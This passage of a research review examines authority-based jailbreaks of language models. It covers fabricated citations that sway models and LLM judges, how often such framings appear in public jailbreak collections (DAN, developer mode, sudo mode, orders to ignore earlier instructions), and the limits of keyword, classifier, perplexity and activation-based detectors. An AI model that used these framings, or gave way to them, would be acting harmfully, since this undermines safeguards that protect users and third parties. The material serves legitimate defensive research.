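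Adding prestige to middle-ranking papers had a much smaller effect. Models chose the boosted papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Falsely adding prestige to a single document may therefore have little effect on the strongest models, at least when the other candidates keep their genuine details.

In a pilot with three small models, venue was the most influential sign of prestige, while the authors' institutions had almost no effect. This seems to conflict with AuthorityBench, where venue didn't matter. This may be because a model choosing among ten papers can use prestige to break near-ties, whereas a model assessing one claim has no other journal to compare. Schuster and colleagues also found source preferences when models had to choose between two conflicting facts.

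Instructions to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strong instruction to judge the abstract alone reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder one, which told models not to consider fame, institutions or citation counts, reduced it to 41.9% overall but raised it by about four points in the three leading commercial models. The strong instruction also cut references to prestige in the models' explanations from 31.6% to 7.6%, a much larger drop, so someone who read only the explanations would overestimate its effect on the recommendations.

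### LLM judges

False citations can also mislead LLM judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. They used a language model to add fabricated citations and scholarly language to the incorrect answers and to rewrite the correct ones in a casual style. They then asked three judges to choose the correct answer in each pair. They also tried warning the judges about authority bias beforehand, and asking them to critique their first decision and reconsider.

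| Judge | Fabricated citations, standard prompt | Fabricated citations, with warning | Fabricated citations, with self-critique | Assertive tone, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

With the standard prompt, Gemma did little better than chance. The casual rewriting of the correct answers could have contributed to these errors, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the citations. Still, the citations seem to have been the main problem. In a related test without citations (last column), the incorrect answers sounded certain and the correct ones sounded hesitant, yet the judges rarely chose the wrong answer. An unimpressive tone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to mislead the judges.

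The warning worked better than self-critique for all three judges. Claude first got 106 pairs wrong, then corrected 62 of them with the warning and 28 with self-critique. In one case where self-critique failed, the judge had chosen an answer that cited a fraudulent, retracted paper on vaccines and autism. In its critique, the judge identified the fraud but still reported no bias, because that answer addressed the question more directly.

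*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that unwarranted claims of authority also affected judges that reason before answering. These judges were fairly stable when they compared answers by human preference, but less so on factual questions.

If the same weakness affects the judges that grade jailbreaks, a fabricated citation could make an answer more convincing to them and raise the jailbreak's measured success rate. Yin and colleagues used harmless facts and asked judges to choose between two answers, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

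The test also can't show whether a warned judge still gives proper weight to good sources. The incorrect answer had the citation in every pair, so a judge that always rejected the cited answer would score 100%. To distinguish better judgement from blanket distrust of citations, the test would need pairs in which the correct answer cites a genuine source.

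## How often authority framings appear in jailbreak prompts

The practical importance of these effects depends partly on how often attackers invoke an authority. Most studies of jailbreak prompts don't label this separately, and instead count broader or related categories, which make up from 2% to 97% of a sample. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers collected and labelled their prompts.

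### Collections of shared prompts

The early counts used prompts that people had posted online for others to copy. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) took 78 of these prompts between February and April 2023 from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks for ChatGPT. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts into ten patterns and three broader types, and settled disagreements by discussion.

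Pretending, which sets up a new situation such as a role-playing game, appeared in 97.4% of the collection (76 prompts). Privilege escalation, which tries to remove the restrictions directly, appeared in 17.9% (14 prompts). Attention shifting, which turns the question into another task such as translation, appeared in 6.4% (5 prompts). The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can belong to several types.

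Authority impersonation falls mainly under privilege escalation, which covers prompts that invoke a superior model, a "sudo" mode (named after the command that grants administrator rights) or a simulated jailbreak. At 25 attempts per prompt, the recorded attempts work out to ten superior-model prompts, two sudo-mode prompts and two simulated-jailbreak prompts. The superior-model prompts are the most likely to contain a model claim. The pretending type is mostly character role play, with 70 prompts, and open fiction is not impersonation. None of the ten patterns covers a cited document or a professional credential, so the study can't show how often either occurred.

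For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger sample of 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks. That share mostly reflects their choice of places. All 225 prompts from a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking counted as jailbreaks, compared with 25 of the 3,930 from AIPRM, a browser extension for general use. Adding another general website would have lowered the share without any change in what attackers did.

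The researchers identified most of the jailbreaks from the tags users had attached to them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks, but they did not check how the prompts were framed.

To find common strategies, Shen and colleagues measured how many character edits would turn one prompt into another and grouped those with similar text. This gave 131 groups, which they call communities, and they named the 11 largest after reading them. At least three of these could contain authority impersonation:

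- "Advanced" prompts announce a developer mode and combine it with deception and orders to ignore earlier instructions.
- "Exception" prompts assert that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules.
- "Basic" prompts replace ChatGPT with a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".

However, the size of a community doesn't measure how often a framing appears. Prompts that make the same false claim in different words can end up in different communities, and one community can contain several strategies.

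Yu and colleagues drew on many of the same websites and forums for their 448 prompts, but sorted them by strategy. Each prompt went into one of five categories:

| Category | Prompts | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating another AI | 218 | 48.7% | 27% |
| Other role play | 141 | 31.5% | 24% |
| Structured response (such as translation or code) | 42 | 9.4% | 20% |
| Hybrid | 37 | 8.3% | 29% |
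| Disguised intent | 10 | 2.2% | 21% |

The first row includes model claims, but also prompts that openly ask ChatGPT to pretend. Disguised intent includes requests presented as research or testing, which come closest to speaker claims, and requests presented as jokes. A claim of expertise inside a long role-play prompt would not show up in the table, because the prompt would count as role play or as a hybrid.

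Two people coded the prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of prompts on which the coders agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both coders used the five categories at the rates in the table, *pₑ* would be about 0.35, and a kappa of 0.873 would mean that they agreed on about 92% of the prompts. They would have disagreed on about 37 prompts, nearly four times the number in the disguised-intent category, so high overall agreement doesn't make the count for a rare category reliable.

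### Attacks written for experiments

People may attack differently when they have to invent the prompts themselves. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model developed at the university. The students worked in groups on tasks drawn from a set of nine. Six tasks were to elicit biased, private, harmful or invented content. The other three, which are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, were to make the model break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, reveal a hidden word, or reveal the system prompt itself.

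The challenge produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages in each. The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand and gave each one as many labels as applied. Of these, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

| Family | Dialogues | Share of all dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 74 | 11.9% |
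| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 7 | 6.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 51 | 3.7% | 12 | 23.5% |

The rows add up to 2,457 labels, or 1.8 per dialogue, so a success in one row often appears in another as well.

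Half of the dialogues contained impersonation or fiction, but this family also includes stories, jokes and games. Its most common technique in combined attacks was role play, with 331 uses. In 240 of those, the student asked Minerva to simulate another AI, which was also the most common approach in Yu and colleagues' collection. These 240 uses probably include most of the model claims, but they also include open pretence, so 240 is not a count of the model claims.

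Speaker claims are harder to count because they are spread across several labels. They can fall under persuasion, privilege escalation or benign context, a technique in the impersonation and fiction family. In Giarrusso and colleagues' examples, a claim of government authorisation counts as benign context, while a statement attributed to an official agency counts as persuasion. In the storeroom example, a visitor might say that they need the code for an approved safety course, or that the fire service wants all staff to know it. Both claims appeal to official backing, but they would probably fall into different families.

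The family totals therefore give only loose limits. If the other two families fell entirely within the impersonation and fiction family, 696 dialogues (51.0%) would belong to at least one of the three. If the families never overlapped, the total would be 1,046 (76.7%). An unknown part of these dialogues made a false claim to authority. Counting only privilege escalation would give 7.3%, but that would leave out most speaker claims and nearly all source claims.

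In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine other models. Each attacker had ten messages to elicit each of 70 harmful answers from each target, for a total of 25,200 messages. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the messages for ten persuasive strategies. A message could have several labels or none.

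One of the ten strategies, impersonating or citing an authority, is the closest match to authority impersonation in any of these studies. A chart in the article shows how often each strategy occurred, but the text gives figures for only four others. Flattery and attempts to build rapport appeared in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research setting in 68.56%, a hypothetical situation in 65.67% and dense technical jargon in 44.42%. The educational figure may include some claims about who the speaker is, because a message from a supposed university researcher could count as educational, as a claim to authority, or as both. But it can't be used to measure how common those claims are.

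These figures also partly reflect the researchers' instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues suggested a range of strategies to the attackers, including impersonating a researcher or official, and found that the attackers mostly kept to these. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear able to succeed. The figures therefore don't show how often a model would impersonate an official if nobody had suggested it, and they show even less about human attackers.

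The judge labelled each message without considering the rest of the conversation, which matters for claims that people make only once. If each conversation has ten messages and the user claims to be a fire inspector only in the first, authority appears in 10% of messages but 100% of conversations. Flattery is easy to repeat in every message, so counting by message makes it look more common than authority even if both occur in the same number of conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled whole dialogues, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

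### How much the definition matters

The 14 privilege-escalation prompts among Liu and colleagues' 78 show how far a count can move within a single collection. The usual way to express the uncertainty from a small sample is a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples and shares near 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

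Here *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 14/78 = 0.179, the formula gives a range from 11.0% to 27.9%. The same calculation for narrower and broader definitions gives:

| What counts as claiming authority | Prompts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudo mode only | 2 | 2.6% | 0.7% to 8.9% |
| Superior model only | 10 | 12.8% | 7.1% to 22.0% |
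| All privilege escalation | 14 | 17.9% | 11.0% to 27.9% |
| Any pretending | 76 | 97.4% | 91.1% to 99.3% |

Collecting more prompts would narrow each interval but would not help decide which row to use. The last row is clearly too broad, since it includes nearly every prompt in which ChatGPT plays a character. The first row is too narrow because a user can claim special rights without mentioning sudo. A researcher could defend either middle row, and neither includes citations or professional credentials.

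The intervals also depend on the assumption that the 78 prompts are independent random draws from a larger population, but they all came from one website, and at least four are successive versions of DAN. If, because of copying, the 78 prompts contained only as much information as 39 independent ones, the interval for privilege escalation would widen to about 9% to 33%. This kind of adjustment cannot correct for prompts that never reached the website.

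Other collections have the same problem with copies. Yu and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept every modified version of well-known prompts, so a prompt with twenty variants counts twenty times. This makes sense for measuring what is available online, but not for counting how many separate ideas attackers have had. In the data from Shen and colleagues, 28 persistent accounts shared about nine jailbreak prompts each, or roughly 250 in total. That is 18% of the collection, so the habits of a few people could noticeably change the mix of prompts.

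### Shared prompts and real traffic

A prompt appears once in a collection however many times people use it. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if prompt *i* claims a false authority and 0 if it doesn't, and let *uᵢ* be the number of times people send it. The share of the collection and the share of actual use are then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i a_i u_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

Suppose ten prompts for getting the storeroom code circulate online, and two of them claim a false authority. Those two make up 20% of the collection. If visitors send each of them 200 times and each of the other eight 25 times, the two account for 400 of 600 uses, or 67%. If visitors instead send each of the two 25 times and each of the other eight 200 times, the two account for 50 of 1,650 uses, or 3%. The studies of shared prompts don't measure use, so their results are compatible with either case.

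Collections probably also miss the simplest authority claims. People don't need a template to write "I'm a nurse", and such a sentence would attract little interest on a jailbreak website. Shared prompts tend to be long. In Yu and colleagues' collection, prompts that simulate another AI average 359 words, while those with a disguised intent average 40.

The student challenge supports this suspicion. Giarrusso and colleagues treat their benign-context technique as equivalent to disguised intent. Students used it in 240 combined attacks, equal in number to about 18% of all dialogues, while disguised intent made up 2.2% of the shared prompts. Benign context was also the most common technique used alone, and more students used it than any other. Some of this gap comes from the labelling, because the students' dialogues could have several labels and each shared prompt had only one category. Still,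 people who had to write their own attacks under time pressure often gave the model an acceptable reason for the request.

Public collections can also miss prompts that are shared privately. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who explicitly asked others not to spread their prompts, apparently to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Before September 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreak prompts, but after that websites supplied more than 75%. The "Exception" prompts appeared only on FlowGPT, one of those websites, and only after May 2023, so the 78 prompts collected from Jailbreak Chat by the end of April could not have included them.

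Nearly 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT targeted GPT-3.5, so the mix of framings may reflect what worked on that model. OpenAI has since replaced it, and attackers may now use other framings against newer models.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) comes closer to real traffic because it took its initial jailbreak tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large sets of logged chatbot conversations. The most common themes in these tactics included role play, coded language, fictional characters and the denial of ethical constraints. Even the top tactics were only a small part of the total, which suggests that real attacks are more varied than a scheme with five or ten categories would imply. The analysis doesn't report what share of users or conversations used each tactic, so it can't show how often people claim authority either.

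In real traffic, labels based only on text would also count the many people who truthfully claim a profession. Deciding which conversations are jailbreaks may be even harder. Authority framings will look common if researchers include every question from a self-described doctor, but including only conversations that produced forbidden content leaves out failed attempts.

A prevalence figure makes sense only for a particular service, period, unit and definition. A provider could produce one by taking a random sample of conversations, identifying jailbreak attempts by a stated rule, and checking whether the claimed authority was false. The last step might be possible for customers with verified accounts, but it usually isn't for anonymous users. The result would become outdated as models and attackers changed.

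### Why frequency is not effectiveness

The most common framings are not always the most successful. In Yu and colleagues' collection, the most common category appeared more than 20 times as often as the least common, but success rates ranged only from 20% to 29%. The most successful category, hybrids, made up 8.3% of the prompts. The researchers excluded prompts with negative votes from forum users, so the collection favoured prompts that users thought worked.

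Liu and colleagues found that two of the rarer patterns had the highest success rates. Simulated jailbreaking succeeded in 93.5% of attempts and superior-model prompts in 93.3%, compared with 87.4% for character role play. These rates overstate jailbreaking success because two of the eight scenarios, political campaigning and government decisions, had no effective restrictions. GPT-4 answered every question in both without a jailbreak prompt. When those scenarios are excluded, the rates fall to 91.3%, 91.1% and 83.2%.

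The remaining advantage of about eight points may not come from authority. The figure for simulated jailbreaking is based on only two prompts, and 13 of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts also used pretending. Liu and colleagues suggest that the more complex structure created by combining privilege escalation with pretending may explain the success.

In the student challenge, privilege escalation did worse than most other families of techniques. It succeeded 11.0% of the time, compared with 6.4% for dialogues with no technique, but those rates come from only 11 and 7 successes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Persuasion did somewhat better at 14.4%, although that family covers much more than appeals to authority. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, so a technique that students used often on that task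 would look more effective than it was.

Popularity can reduce a prompt's effectiveness, because developers are more likely to notice and block prompts that circulate widely. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of DAN 200 times each. Version 5.0 succeeded 93 times and version 9.0 succeeded every time, and they attribute the difference to OpenAI blocking the older patterns. Shen and colleagues found that after an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tested had a success rate below 10%. The collection's totals count these prompts the same as the ones that still worked.

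Hagendorff and colleagues report that their attackers succeeded for 97% of the requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced the most harmful grade of answer in any of the ten turns, so each request had 360 chances to succeed. The strategy frequencies cover every message, including those that failed. One of the four attackers, Qwen3 235B, wrote a quarter of the messages but obtained the most harmful grade for only 13% of the requests, often because it revealed its tactics to the target.

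## Detecting false authority in prompts

A company can try to detect when a visitor is tricking its assistant into giving out the storeroom code. Software can search the message for suspicious words, a second model can read the conversation, and a probe can measure the assistant's activations. Someone can also check whether the handbook prints the code, as the visitor claims. Only this last check tests whether the claimed authority is false. The other methods look for features that are common in attacks but can also appear in honest messages.

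Two rates describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so neither rate means much without the other.

### Suspicious words

The simplest method is to search for keywords. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) uses keyword lists to label successful jailbreak prompts with any of 28 techniques. The list for "research context" includes "research", "study", "academic" and "paper", the list for "expert framing" includes "expert", "professional" and "authority", and the list for attempts to confuse the model includes "but".

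These lists describe prompts already known to be attacks and would make a poor detector. A student's question about how to structure an academic paper would match at least three of the labels. Authority framings also use the vocabulary of real researchers and officials, so a better imitation is harder to detect with a word list.

A trained classifier can weigh many words together. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several such classifiers on the prompts collected by Shen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. The best was a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model. Over 30 random splits of the data, it averaged 98.3% recall and 98.4% accuracy, which imply a false positive rate of about 1.6%. A simpler classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 95.7% recall, so vocabulary alone is enough to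 identify most of these jailbreak prompts.

The most common words in the jailbreak prompts included "OpenAI", "ethical", "guidelines" and "developer". Hawkins and colleagues conclude that attackers often write about the model's maker and its rules. Prompts that announce a developer mode or an unrestricted model typically do this, but a request to summarise an invented chemistry paper need not mention the maker or the rules.

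They also tested the classifier on jailbreak types they had left out of training. Recall was 100% for superior-model and sudo-mode prompts, 96% for simulated jailbreaking and character role play, and 92% for ethical appeals. The researchers attribute the perfect scores partly to similar types that remained in the training data. Some prompts of the excluded type may also have remained, because another classifier with just over 80% accuracy had assigned many of the type labels. None of the five types was a source claim or a professional credential.

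The task may also have been easier because many of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection came from different communities than the harmless prompts, so a classifier could score well by learning how each community writes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested for this problem by holding out one whole dataset at a time. The resulting scores were very different from those in ordinary cross-validation, where the same datasets supply both training and test prompts.

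### Unusual text

A perplexity filter ignores what the words mean and measures how surprising a language model finds them:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *xᵢ*, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. It works against attacks that add a string of gibberish found by computer search, because such strings are very improbable.

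Filtering out prompts with high perplexity hardly helped against the invented citations of DarkCite. Yang and colleagues set the perplexity limit at 100, and the attack's success rate stayed at 76% on Llama 2 and fell only from 45% to 44% on Llama 3. The citations are fluent and follow the familiar order of author, year, title and journal, so most of the prompts were below the limit. A stricter limit would start to reject real citations, which have the same format.

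Another defence in the same test, RA-LLM, runs the prompt several times with random parts deleted and checks how often the model refuses. It cut the attack's success rate to 29% on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3, but only from 97% to 83% on GPT-3.5. The deletions may damage the citation enough to expose the request behind it, though the experiment didn't test this. The extra runs also make the method slower.

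### Language models as detectors

An LLM judge can consider what a conversation is about as well as how it is worded. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge on 91 successful attacks from their student challenge. They left out attempts to extract the system prompt or break its arbitrary rules, because malicious intent is harder to establish there. GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". They ran the test once with only basic instructions and once with their taxonomy in the prompt.

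| Did GPT-5 detect the attack? | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with and without the taxonomy | 58 | 63.7% |
| Only with the taxonomy | 13 | 14.3% |
| Only without the taxonomy | 2 | 2.2% |
| Neither time | 18 | 19.8% |

The taxonomy raised detection from 65.9% to 78.0%. If it had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. The largest gain, 29.4 percentage points, was for attempts to make the model invent facts. However, the researchers had refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, so it may fit these attacks better than new ones.

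The test included no harmless dialogues, so every error was a missed attack, and a judge that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks, or may only have made it more likely to label any dialogue a jailbreak. The techniques it lists include presenting a request as academic research and citing an expert, which honest users also do. Telling these explanations apart would require harmless dialogues with the same features.

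GPT-5 was much worse at identifying how an attack worked. In a second test, it read each conversation except the model's last reply and listed the techniques used. On average, it found 22% of the correct technique families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For more specific techniques, recall rose from 14% to 20% with the taxonomy. These labels would be too unreliable for a company that wanted to ask for a login after a speaker claim but ignore a forged system message.

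### Separating goal from framing in the activations

Some detectors use the internal activations of the model under attack. In February 2026, Farzam and colleagues published a method that tries to separate what a prompt asks for from how it asks. They write a prompt as

$$X = S(G, F)$$

where *G* is the goal, *F* is the framing and *S* is the process that combines them into text. They then describe refusal as a weighing of rewards and penalties:

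$$\Pi(X) = \omega(F)^{\top}(r_T - b_T)$$

The goal determines a task *T*, with rewards *r* and penalties *b* for several considerations. The framing determines the weights *ω*. The model complies if the total Π is above a threshold *U*.

Suppose giving out the storeroom code scores +4 for helpfulness and −6 for security, and the threshold for complying is 0. With both weights at 1, the total is −2 and the assistant refuses. If a visitor's claim to be a fire inspector raises the weight on helpfulness to 1.2 and lowers the weight on security to 0.5, the total becomes 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. The assistant now complies, although the task and its consequences are the same.

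The formula describes a false claim well but a true one less well. If the visitor really is a fire inspector, sharing the code is less dangerous, so the penalty should be smaller, but the formula has no term for whether the claim is true. Farzam and colleagues use the formula to motivate their detector and do not fit it to any model's behaviour.

GoalFrameBench is a dataset of 6,269 prompts for learning the two parts of a prompt, its goal and its framing. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing harmful and harmless prompts, giving each one a new goal in the same framing or a new framing for the same goal. For example, an inspector's request for the storeroom code has the same goal as a manager's request for it, and the same framing as the inspector's request for the opening hours. The dataset also includes the goals without any framing.

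They then attached a small network, ReDAct, to one layer of a language model whose own weights stayed fixed. The network turns the layer's activations Φ into a goal vector *v_g* and a framing vector *v_f*. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\langle v_g, v_f\rangle^2\right] + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\lVert \hat h(v_g, v_f) - \Phi\rVert^2$$

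The contrastive term pulls the goal vectors of two prompts together if the prompts share a goal and pushes them apart if they don't. It treats framing vectors the same way, based on whether the prompts share a framing. The middle term discourages a prompt's goal and framing vectors from pointing in the same direction. The final term requires a decoder *ĥ* to rebuild the original activations from these two vectors, so the network can't discard information to make the separation easier.

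The two vectors only partly separated the goal from the framing. In Llama 3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vector, and the framing explained 18%. For the framing vector, the framing explained 22% and the goal explained 18%.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It takes about 1,200 harmless prompts, rescales their framing vectors to have equal spread in every direction, and keeps the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variation. For a new prompt with rescaled vector *z*, the score is the part that those directions don't cover:

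$$s(x) = \lVert z - PP^{\top}z\rVert^2$$

Here *P* contains the retained directions. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile for harmless prompts, so it should flag about 5% of similar harmless ones. One version uses the model's last layer, and another uses 250 labelled prompts to select the layer that best separates attacks from harmless prompts.

The table shows accuracy on GoalFrameBench, with an earlier activation-based detector called JBShield for comparison. For the last column, the researchers built the harmless reference from some goal categories and tested on others.

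| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer | Selected layer, new goal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2-7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
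| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

With a selected layer, FrameShield beat JBShield on every model, by an average of 14 points. On new goals, its average fell only from 81% to 74%, which Farzam and colleagues describe as strong performance and attribute to the method's reliance on framing. But Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the best score, lost 29 points. The test also keeps the same framings, so it doesn't measure how FrameShield would handle an unfamiliar way of claiming authority.

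The accuracy figures hide the false positives. The researchers also report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the last layer of Llama 2-7B, accuracy was 58% and F1 was 0.70. If every model faced the same mix of attacks and harmless prompts, these scores imply that the detector flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts, when its threshold should have limited this to 5%.

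A second comparison used the original attacks behind GoalFrameBench. FrameShield with Vicuna-7B reached 97% accuracy, against 75% for the classifier Llama Guard. The F1 scores also cast doubt on this comparison, because the two detectors seem to have been tested on different mixes of prompts. Llama Guard's F1 of 0.85 matches its accuracy if every prompt was an attack. FrameShield's F1 of 0.86 matches its accuracy only if roughly a tenth of the prompts were attacks, and a detector that never flagged anything would be about 90% accurate on such a test.

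### Layer-by-layer detection and unseen attacks

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, published the same month, make no attempt to separate framing from goal. They collect the activations of many prompts at one layer into a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt, token position and activation dimension. They then approximate the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

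$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

The vectors *a* give each prompt 20 numbers, which measure how strongly it shows each of 20 patterns. A small classifier uses these numbers to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Repeating this for each layer shows where the two kinds of prompt differ most. Across eight models, the classifiers separated them well, often from early layers onwards.

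The researchers also used the classifiers to interrupt attacks. In a version of Llama 3.1-8B without its safety training, they skipped any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 70%. On 200 new prompts, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 answers intact.

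The 78% includes attacks that counted as stopped because the model's output was broken or repetitive, so it is not a detection rate. The published counts also don't include a run with every layer in place, so some of the 78 attacks might have failed anyway. The test and training jailbreaks came from the same public collection. Most of the 22 that got through used personas, claims that the model never refuses, or forced speaker names. These are close to model claims and role imitation, but such prompts also dominate the collection.

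The two February methods need different information. FrameShield's reference contains only harmless prompts, so in principle the method could flag a framing that nobody has labelled as an attack, though its network did learn from harmful examples. Kadali and Papalexakis's method needs labelled jailbreaks for every layer. Their results can't be ranked against FrameShield's because they left out attacks made by PAIR, a program that rewrites prompts until they work, while Farzam and colleagues started from harmful prompts that PAIR supplied.

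A broader test suggests that detectors trained on known attacks often fail on new ones. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed. On methods included in training, accuracy was above 80% for three of five models and at least 70% for the other two. When they left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. A probe trained to recognise fake developer modes may therefore be of little use for recognising invented citations. Role probes partly avoid this problem because they look for forged speakers rather than known attacks, but they address only role imitation.

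### Checking the claim itself

For a source claim, the most direct defence is to ask whether the source is real. Yang and colleagues tried two additions to the system prompt. One told the model to verify any references against what it knew and to say if it couldn't confirm them. The other told it to review the references for harmful or misleading content and to decline if it found any. The defence pass rate is the share of DarkCite attacks that failed to get a harmful answer:

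| System prompt | Llama 2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 0% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Check authenticity | 64% | 11% | 80% | 53% | 52% |
| Check for harm | 86% | 13% | 98% | 99% | 74% |

Prompting a model to consider what a citation was for worked better than prompting it to consider whether the citation was genuine. The instruction about harm raised the pass rate from 11% to 74%, while the instruction about authenticity raised it to 52%. On GPT-4 the difference was 46 points. The researchers' summary attributes the 74% to a defence that verifies both authenticity and harm, but they give no figure for the two instructions together.

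Neither instruction had the model look anything up, so it could rely only on what it remembered from its training data, and models often treat invented things as real. In the printed example of the authenticity check, the model replies that it can't access outside repositories, which would be true even if the repository were genuine. The researchers tested only attacks, so a model that refused every prompt containing a reference would have scored 100%. Vicuna's low rates also suggest that such an instruction helps little if a model's safety training is weak.

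Software could check a citation by searching a library catalogue for the title or looking up the reference's identification number. This would expose many of DarkCite's citations, because a language model made them up. But a missing record is weak evidence of an attack. The source may be new, unpublished or internal to a company, or a student may have copied a false reference from another chatbot in good faith.

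Finding a cited source shows only that it exists, so the lookup must also include checking that the source says what the prompt claims. Even an accurate citation does not establish the user's purpose, since someone who intends to poison a neighbour can accurately cite a real toxicology paper.

Attackers could also adapt to a lookup by citing real papers, which Ge and colleagues found worked about as well as invented ones on several models. A lookup is more useful for making honest answers accurate. If the assistant can retrieve the handbook, it can quote the text instead of inventing a line, and it can apply the handbook's access rules.

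A staff login, which can verify a speaker claim, has the same limit, since a real employee can still steal from the storeroom.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. If *π* is the share of messages that are attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

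$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, or 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged messages, about 9%, are attacks.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
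|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 20% | 95 | 19,980 | 0.5% |

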